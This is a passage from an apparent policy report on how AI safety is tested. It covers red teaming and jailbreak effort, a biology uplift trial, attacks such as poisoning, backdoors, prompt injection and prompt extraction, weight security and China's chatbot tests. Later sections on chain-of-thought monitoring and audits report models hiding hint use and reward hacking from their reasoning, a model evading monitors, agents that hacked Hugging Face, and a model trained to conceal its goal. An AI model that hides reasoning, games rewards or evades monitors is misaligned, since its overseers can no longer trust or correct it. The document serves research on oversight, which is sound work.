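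Bullwinkel and colleagues give a theoretical reason for thinking about effort in this way. If a model has any chance of producing a certain output, some long enough input will elicit it. They conclude that developers can't make a model impossible to break, and should aim to make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker. A figure such as AISI's seven hours can help them judge this, but they have to weigh it against what the attacker gains. Seven hours would be little effort for real help with a biological weapon.

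### From a dangerous answer to a working virus

When a red team defeats a model's biological safeguards, the text it obtains may be wrong, or useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. AISI gives this caution about its own results. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier criticised OpenAI's study of biological threats for leaving out the practical steps.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested some of those steps in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked for eight weeks in a real laboratory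 on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. The models often gave wrong details for the task that needed the most planning, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

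AI may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. More people in the AI group grew cells successfully (69 per cent against 55 per cent), and a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

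The results are very different when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. AISI found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus. A company would therefore see a large increase in danger if it tested only written work, but might see none if it tested only the completed laboratory sequence.

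Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so their work was easier than a real attacker's. But the trial included no trained biologists, and the models it used are now more than a year old. AISI says that beginners in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, though it has published few details. Anthropic now treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with known weapons, and it would be unwise to relax its filters based on what beginners did with 2025 models.

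The trial shows that the number of dangerous answers a red team gets can't be used to measure danger. A successful jailbreak is still a good reason to repair the safeguard, because nobody knows who will use the jailbreak next. To judge how much harm it could lead to, researchers have to watch people try to use the answers.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, on models including GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk would "verge on security theater", meaning protection that reassures people without making them much safer.

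All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Companies often gave few details of their repairs, so outsiders could not tell whether the problems were fixed. Examples of the findings were published for only three exercises, and the full cost was published for none. Feffer and colleagues also suspect that a company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it usually cannot enforce it. Red teaming could then become a stamp of approval, much like the performance that Majumdar and colleagues describe.

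The same researchers found that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had apparently missed. They acknowledge that they worked only from what companies had made public, and a company may fix faults without announcing it. They object mainly to broad claims of safety, and they want developers to keep red teaming alongside other checks.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since described specific repairs. Testers of an early version of DALL-E found a type of request that got past its defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Testers of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes began to imitate the user's voice, which could have helped fraudsters. OpenAI added protections, including an automatic check that the model keeps to its approved voices. Together with Microsoft's repair of its video service, these cases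 show that red teaming is not only a performance.

These cases don't show that red teams find most of the serious faults. The companies chose which cases to describe, and a company has little reason to publish a fault it found but didn't fix. Outside pressure may also have more effect than the finding itself. Feffer and colleagues mention researchers who told OpenAI about a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI changed the product and its terms of use only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after they had told the company.

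Releasing a model after red teaming has found failures doesn't by itself mean the testing was for show, because release may be the right decision if engineers have fixed the faults. OpenAI halted a rollout in September 2026, which shows that a company will sometimes stop, but the public doesn't know whether a red team's findings were the reason. It is fair to say red teaming is for show when a company cites it as proof of safety without describing its scope, its results or the repairs.

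### How to measure what red teams miss

Better reports would settle part of the argument. Feffer and colleagues want reports to state at least the resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set in advance, what the company did about the findings, and what other tests it ran. If companies also published the results of the second round of attacks, outsiders could see whether the fixes had worked.

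To find out whether red teams catch the failures that matter, someone would have to compare their findings with later failures. A developer could file its red team's report with an outside body before release, then record every serious failure over the following year. For each failure, the testers would have found it, looked for that kind of harm and missed it, or never looked. If they had never looked for most of the failures, the developer would need wider threat models. If they had looked for most of them and missed them, it would need better testers or more time. The comparison would work only for failures that happen often enough to be counted, such as agents deleting files.

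Two teams working separately could give an earlier estimate of how many faults remain. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one team finds 40 serious faults and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, so its 30 are probably about half of all the faults, which would total 60. Together the teams found 50, so about 10 remain. This is probably an underestimate, because some faults are easy for everyone to find and the hardest ones may be on neither list.

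A developer could also plant faults in a test copy of a model and count how many the red team finds. AISI has run a similar contest, an "auditing game" to evaluate ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. The developer knows which faults were planted and so can tell which ones the red team missed, but planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

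Laboratory trials would have to continue as models improve, and they would need more participants. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people in each group because they expected roughly 19 per cent of beginners to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. With success rates near 6 per cent, a trial would need several times as many people to detect even a doubling. Such a trial takes months, and developers will probably have released newer models before the results are ready.

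## What does a security assessment of a model establish?

A security assessor works through an inventory of the company's assets and the controls that protect them, looking for evidence that each control is in place. Because the assessor has to account for everything in the inventory, an assessment can reach parts of the company that a red team, which picks an attack and sees how far it gets, would not choose to attack. But evidence that a control is in place does not show that it works.

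Suppose a company requires two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights. An assessor can read the rule, inspect the software setting and review a month of approvals. These checks don't show what would happen if an attacker stole both employees' passwords or found an old copy of the weights on another server. To find out, someone has to try these attacks, which makes red teaming part of the assessment.

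China's content-safety test for chatbots is also called a security assessment, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. The two kinds of assessment have little in common, and a model could pass one and fail the other.

### Attacks on data, models and software

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which assessors can use to draw up their lists. The catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks partly by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. Attackers may want to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong results, extract private information or get round the limits on its use. They may control some of the training data, the questions the model receives, the documents it reads or its weights.

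In a poisoning attack, someone plants material in the training data. Developers collect much of their data from the web, sometimes through published lists of addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a domain on such a list and replace its contents. The planted text can give the model a backdoor, such as a phrase that later switches off its refusals. To guard against this, a dataset's publisher can issue a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, and the developer can check that the downloaded file matches. An assessor can easily confirm that a developer does this. But a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the publisher made the fingerprint, so the check misses any poisoning that happened earlier. Vassilev and colleagues warn that poisoned examples can be very hard to find in a large dataset, and that backdoors can survive later safety training.

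An evasion attack alters an input to make the model produce a wrong output. For example, researchers have made image classifiers label stop signs as speed-limit signs. In theory, detecting such inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. New defences often look strong until someone tries an attack their designers did not foresee, so an assessor learns little from the presence of a detector alone.

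Chatbots and agents have a related weakness, because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by typing text that overrides the developer's instructions (direct injection) or hiding it in material the model will read (indirect injection). Filters catch some of these attacks, and the developer can also limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds. Such limits are easier to assess than filters, because assessors can establish from the software, for example, whether an agent that reads strangers' emails also has permission to make payments.

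Attackers can also extract information through the prompts they give a model. Given the right opening words, a model may continue with a passage from its training data, including someone's phone number. Attackers can also extract the hidden prompts that guide a model's behaviour in a product. For some combinations of models and prompt collections, researchers extracted more than 60 per cent of the prompts by asking a small set of fixed questions.

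Differential privacy is a defence of training data that comes with a mathematical guarantee. If a developer trains a model with it, any given result is, roughly, at most *e*^ε times as likely with a particular person's record in the data as without it. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.1, so an attacker can learn almost nothing about the person. But strong protection makes a model less accurate, and organisations often choose much larger values of ε. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, which gives a factor of about 330 million. The actual protection may be far better than this worst-case limit, but an assessor who records only that a company "uses differential privacy" has learned very little about how well the data is protected.

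The assessor can get better evidence from canaries, which are invented records that the developer inserts into the training data. After training, the assessor tries to make the model repeat them. If it does, it may repeat real records too. If it doesn't, the developer knows only that the assessor's methods failed.

The last part of the inventory is the supply chain, which includes software libraries, plug-ins and models from other companies. Assessors can scan ordinary code for known flaws, but they can't find a backdoor in a model's weights by reading them. Researchers have shown that a model can behave well in its original form and harmfully after a user compresses it to run on a smaller device, so an assessor who examined only the original would miss the harmful behavior.

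Vassilev and colleagues caution that many defences against these attacks are supported only by experiments and have no theoretical guarantee. NIST chose not to specify in its catalogue how much risk an organisation should accept, so two assessors could use the same list and disagree about whether a product is secure enough.

### Five levels of protection for the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) covers only the theft of a model's weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 methods of attack. These range from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The report defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers each should stop.

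| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Software that hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
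| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. A company can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another, because an attacker can steal a forgotten second copy of the weights however well the first is protected. Red teaming starts at SL2 and becomes more demanding at higher levels. By SL4, the company should regularly try to steal its own weights, so an assessment at that level would include evidence that the controls work.

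The hardware limit in SL4 is unusual because it is easy to calculate how long it can delay a thief. If a model's weights fill one terabyte (a million megabytes) and the storage system can send out only one megabyte per second, copying them all takes almost 12 days. At a hundredth of that speed, it takes more than three years. The limit works even if the thief controls the software, but it does not stop somebody from carrying out a disk. RAND's experts also argued heatedly about whether such limits would seriously interfere with legitimate work.

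The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Evidence from past attacks can't resolve this disagreement, because most operations by well-resourced states never become public. An assessor can therefore certify basic protection against requirements that most experts accept, but has to choose between disputed views to judge that a company is at SL4.

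In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, now wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Each system that uses the most sensitive weights would stay within one building, on a network with no outside connection. Staff would have to move any large amount of data between buildings on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 buildings for running finished models, but these would have limited connectivity and fixed software.

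Even a company at SL5 could lose much of what makes its models valuable. Its researchers keep their methods in documents, code and memory, and can reveal some of them in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways of stealing this knowledge and proposes five separate levels for protecting it. The levels for weights also don't measure what a model does to others, so a high rating would not have covered the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, but leave specific defences against it to later drafts.

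### What developers say about their own security

In the study of the 2023 White House commitments, developers scored an average of 17 per cent for securing model weights. Anthropic describes its security using its own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASL). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model under ASL-3, which aims partly to prevent theft of the weights.

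That same month, Anthropic narrowed what the ASL-3 security standard covers. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any state-compromised insider. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and the change may have reflected what the company could realistically do. But an assessor checking the company against its own standard would then have had no reason to report those insiders as a weakness.

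Anthropic changed its approach in version 3 of the policy, in 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company's security must now protect against insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. This recommendation is not a claim that Anthropic has reached SL4. According to an unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and needs help from the national security community.

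Outsiders can check little of this. One risk report by Anthropic, more than 100 pages long, has about two pages on the security of the weights, in its appendices. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing to their draft, though this does not imply that either endorses all of it. The 2028 or 2029 target suggests that people close to the leading companies don't think any of them has reached SL5.

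### What a certificate covers

No company can obtain a certificate for one of RAND's levels, which RAND offers as guidance and describes as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The certificates that companies can obtain do not establish whether they meet one of these levels.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, keep records and correct problems. A certification body audits these arrangements in the parts of the business that the organisation chooses to include. ISO/IEC 27001, an older standard, covers information security in a similar way. A company with both certificates has shown an outsider that it has procedures for finding and handling risks, but not which attackers could steal its model weights. It may also have identified a serious risk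 and decided to accept it.

American government schemes specify more of the controls. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, a standard for protecting sensitive government information, and eventually the top level of CMMC, a certification scheme for defence contractors. SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for cloud services that US agencies use. Each is one of many requirements, so complying with FedRAMP High meets only part of SL4. Some certificates cover even less, such as the FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 3 or above that Thiergart and colleagues require for devices that encrypt traffic between buildings.

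The draft SL5 standard is among the newest written specifically for AI, but it does not yet provide for an outside certifier. It borrows the construction rules for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence, and makes the company's chief security officer or site security manager the accreditation authority, so a company could approve its own building.

### China's test before a public launch

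Chinese developers file an assessment with the authorities before they offer a chatbot to the public. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out the procedure in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. The Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft the national standard.

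Both documents list 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include incitement to subvert the state, extremism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

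The developer first samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. Next, it builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and three banks of test questions, which it should update at least monthly. The table lists the tests that follow, as the 2025 standard describes them.

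| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of prohibited content |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% free of prohibited content |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% free of all 31 risks |
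| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The pass marks are the same in both documents. The 2024 document has them all in the main text, but the 2025 standard includes only the 5 per cent limit on sources and the 90 per cent mark for answers among its requirements. The rest are in an appendix "for reference".

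Under the 2024 document, the developer can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. It marks each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and attaches evidence. If the developer does the assessment in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal assessments sign the report, which goes to the authorities with the filing. A developer that misses some requirements reports partial compliance and explains what it plans to do.

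The two refusal tests complement each other. A chatbot could avoid almost every prohibited answer by refusing to discuss politics or history, but it would fail the last test, which includes questions on China's political system, beliefs and national heroes. To pass, it has to answer such questions in a way the assessor finds acceptable. A pass is therefore partly evidence that the model follows China's censorship rules.

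A model can reach the 90 per cent mark despite a serious weakness. The bank needs only 20 questions on each of the seven risks to other people's rights, or 140 out of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 70 of them, and a model could fail every one and still score 93 per cent if it did well on everything else. The developer also writes the questions. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and doesn't require the developer to keep those questions out of the final test. A good score may therefore be weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar questions.

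Sampling training data is also poor protection against poisoning. If one item in 100,000 contained a backdoor, a random sample of 4,000 would have only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. Even if the sample did include one, the person checking it could still miss it, because they would be looking for prohibited content and a poisoned item can look harmless. The 2025 standard requires regular checks for backdoors and monitoring for injection attacks, but under its reference method, assessors confirm these by reading technical plans and records. They don't have to plant a backdoor to see whether the developer's method finds it.

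The assessment does not score the most serious dangers. The 2024 document tells developers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but this is in a chapter that the assessment does not cover. The 2025 standard has no such passage. A Chinese chatbot that passes has met a standard for public content, but its developer may not know whether it could help to make a weapon or whether a foreign intelligence service could steal it.

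### How to find out whether the controls hold

The argument for secrecy is stronger for security assessments than for most of the other measures. Supporters of self-governance can also point out that companies already have reason to protect weights that were expensive to produce. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. But if a thief uses the model for cyberattacks, the public may lose much more than the company, and RAND warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its employer. Supporters of mandatory verification would therefore have outside examiners publish the security level each company has reached.

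The value of protecting one company's weights is still open to doubt. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that highly capable models will remain widely available, protection would mainly delay others' access to similar capabilities. Some SL4 and SL5 measures would also slow research and collaboration, and RAND's experts disagreed most about these.

A trial could show which side is right about the controls. Each company would store a worthless file as large as its model weights and protect it in the same way. An outside team would try to steal the file and publish the result and the effort it took, but not the method. The case for a legal duty would be weaker if companies that had assessed themselves kept the file as safe as those with outside assessors. It would be much stronger if the outside assessments predicted the thefts and the companies' own did not. Sceptics would be right about assessments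 in general if the team succeeded as often at companies with good ratings as at those with poor ones.

Chinese regulators could test their own procedure more cheaply by putting a few hundred secret questions to each chatbot after its developer had filed a report, then comparing the chatbot's score with the one in the report. A large gap would suggest that the developer had trained its model for the reported test.

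## Do explanations show why a model acts as it does?

A chatbot's refusals look the same whether its safety training worked or it detected that it was being tested. Explainability researchers hope to tell these cases apart by looking for what caused the output.

Explainable AI uses three main kinds of explanation. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a result, which could help a bank explain to an applicant why it rejected them. A model's written reasoning is the text it produces while working out an answer, and a company can scan that text for signs of misconduct. Interpretability research might let an auditor find an aim that doesn't appear in the model's text. All three can produce explanations that are convincing but wrong.

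### Dividing a score among the inputs

The best-known attribution method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. For a model, the inputs are the players and the output is the winnings. A program calculates the output for every possible subset of the inputs, measures how much the output changes when input *i* joins each subset, and takes a weighted average:

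φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of inputs, *S* is a subset that does not contain *i*, and v(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a loan model uses only an applicant's income and debt, and a higher score makes approval more likely.

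| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Debt only | 0.40 |
| Both inputs | 0.80 |

Two inputs can be added in two orders. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first (from 0.30 to 0.50) and 0.40 if it comes second (from 0.40 to 0.80), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. Debt adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.50, the difference between 0.30 and 0.80. Shapley values always sum to the whole difference, so a lender who has to justify a score can account for all of it.

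The sum is exact, but the Shapley values depend on whose data the program uses to fill in "unknown" inputs. A loan model, for example, can't run without an income figure, so the program substitutes other people's incomes. The number of subsets also doubles with each extra input. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million, so most software estimates the values from a sample.

### Why confidence in attribution fell

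Early users often judged an explanation by whether it looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed how misleading this could be. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. The researchers replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and drew the maps again. The maps from two methods, Gradients and GradCAM, changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same, so they could not have been explaining what the classifier had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no trained model. Such maps can still look sensible, because an outline of a bird seems like a good explanation for the label "bird".

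*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest company could manipulate the explanations of its model. LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution tools, alter a person's details and measure how the model's output changes, but the altered records often look unlike those of any real person. A company could therefore build a model that discriminates against real people but behaves innocuously on the altered records. One of the researchers' models judged criminal defendants purely by race, yet the explanations did not list race as an important factor.

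Even accurate explanations may not help the people who read them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked 1,626 people to judge beer and book reviews or answer questions from a law-school entrance test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve results significantly more than showing how confident the AI was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

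Newer work has found further problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for models as flexible as a neural network, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at how the output would respond to a change in one input. In the loan example, a value of 0.30 for income does not mean that earning slightly more would help the applicant, and an input assigned a value of zero may still affect the result. The theorem only rules out guarantees made without further assumptions, but the methods also failed in experiments on eight standard datasets.

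Even the ranking of reasons can change from one run to the next. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model refuses a loan. SHAP ranks the loan's size, the applicant's existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three reasons. A second run, with the same model and applicant, ranks savings, current account status and credit history highest. The two runs compared the applicant with different random samples of other people. The researchers found this kind of disagreement across several datasets and models, even when the model was highly confident. A larger sample helps but requires more computation. A common shortcut is to condense the other people into a few typical profiles. This gave steadier results, but they could differ sharply from those based on the full data.

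*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) is the newest human study, and its team works mostly at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The researchers collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, and tested eight versions of Shapley values against giving no explanation. None reliably made decisions more accurate, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. The usual technical scores for explanations did not predict which ones people would find clear. The study covered only tabular data, such as transactions, and the researchers caution that results for images or language may differ.

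Banks have a practical reason to keep using explanations, because American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a careful way to produce them. The method compares the rejected applicant with approved applicants, swaps whole groups of related details between them, and divides the difference in score among those groups. The shares add up exactly to that difference, but the method doesn't check whether a mixture of two people's details describes a plausible person.

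Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach of choosing a specific question and running the model many times to answer it. If an applicant asks whether paying off a debt would help, the bank can change the debt figure and run the model again. An auditor can change race or postcode in thousands of applications and count how many decisions change. The auditor needs access to the model and records realistic enough that a model built to deceive auditors would process them like real applications. The results tell the auditor less than a full explanation of the model's decisions would, but they are much harder to dispute.

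### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Feature attribution suits a model with 20 inputs better than a chatbot that has read a long conversation. Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This makes it easier for a company to supervise its models, because another model can read the steps as they appear and raise an alarm. OpenAI has said that such monitoring would probably have caught the agents that hacked Hugging Face if it had been running, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

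Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a user's stated opinion. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning is complete. In a related experiment, models learned to earn high marks by using a flaw in the scoring, but mentioned the flaw less than 2 per cent of the time.

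In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The share of hints that models mentioned ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this share better than model size did. The share also varied by type of hint, with models mentioning only 35.5 per cent of "consistency" hints and 53.9 per cent of those that encouraged them to agree with the user.

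The two studies graded the text differently, so their figures for DeepSeek's models, 39 per cent and a year later 90 per cent, are not directly comparable. When Young applied three grading methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Planted hints are also an artificial test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked at ordinary questions without hints and found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

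Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which written reasoning can mislead, each of which needs its own test.

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and writes plausible reasons afterwards | Plant a hint that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the extra text to work out the answer, but the words don't reflect the work | Remove or alter parts of the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse |
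| The choice of words carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether the answer gets worse |

A developer that reports only the first test could miss the other two faults. Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none of the three reported a full set of tests.

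A monitor can work even if a model's explanations are not perfectly faithful, since it needs only enough evidence of misconduct to raise an alarm. A company looking for sabotage could therefore accept the result of one study that Young cites, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

But this evidence is getting weaker in some of the most capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models. When Astra misbehaved, its reasoning contained less incriminating information than theirs, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and has more control over what it writes. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor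 than past models, but found its reasoning still legible and informative.

OpenAI added that the evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests in which staff told it to try. The company also said that it had found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI released the model. Davies and Bearman conclude that embarrassment alone may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning, because a model that can think without writing may be faster and more capable. Each company may hesitate to give up that advantage unless its competitors do too.

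Outsiders often can't read a model's original reasoning text. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic offered full text or summaries, but left the reasoning out by default for its most capable models. A summary may omit a hesitation or change of mind that an auditor would want to see. Final answers can't replace the reasoning text either, because Young's keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Developers have some reason to withhold the full text, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman would therefore give access only to qualified outsiders, such as embedded evaluators.

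Access to a model's written reasoning would not guarantee that anyone understands it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models grade another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. They graded 42 per cent of 59 analyses correctly, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53 per cent. In one case, all three accepted an explanation of a flaw that human experts rejected as technically impossible. The reasoning may have accurately recorded how the model reached its mistake, but the jury still missed it.

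### Looking for features inside the model

If a model can leave the reasons for its behaviour out of everything it writes, researchers have to examine its computation. As a language model processes each word or part of a word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it may help represent many unrelated ideas. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that tend to appear when the text concerns one recognisable thing, such as regulation or flattery.

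A common tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network. It converts each list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

The first term measures how far the rebuilt list, x̂, is from the original. The second grows with the total strength of the features in use, and λ sets its weight. To keep both terms small, the autoencoder has to represent each moment of the computation with only a few features. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

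The label given to a feature is a guess, because a feature that appears in passages about lying might represent lying, fiction or courtroom drama. Researchers can test the label by strengthening or weakening the feature as the model runs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts. This test gives better evidence than a plausible label alone, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder has found every feature that matters.

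*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known trial of these tools, a blind audit at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. For example, the model was trained on text claiming that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know how the model had been trained then had three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

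This result is encouraging for anyone who wants auditors to have deep access. It is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the flaws the model exploited. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of a tool from the skill of the people using it.

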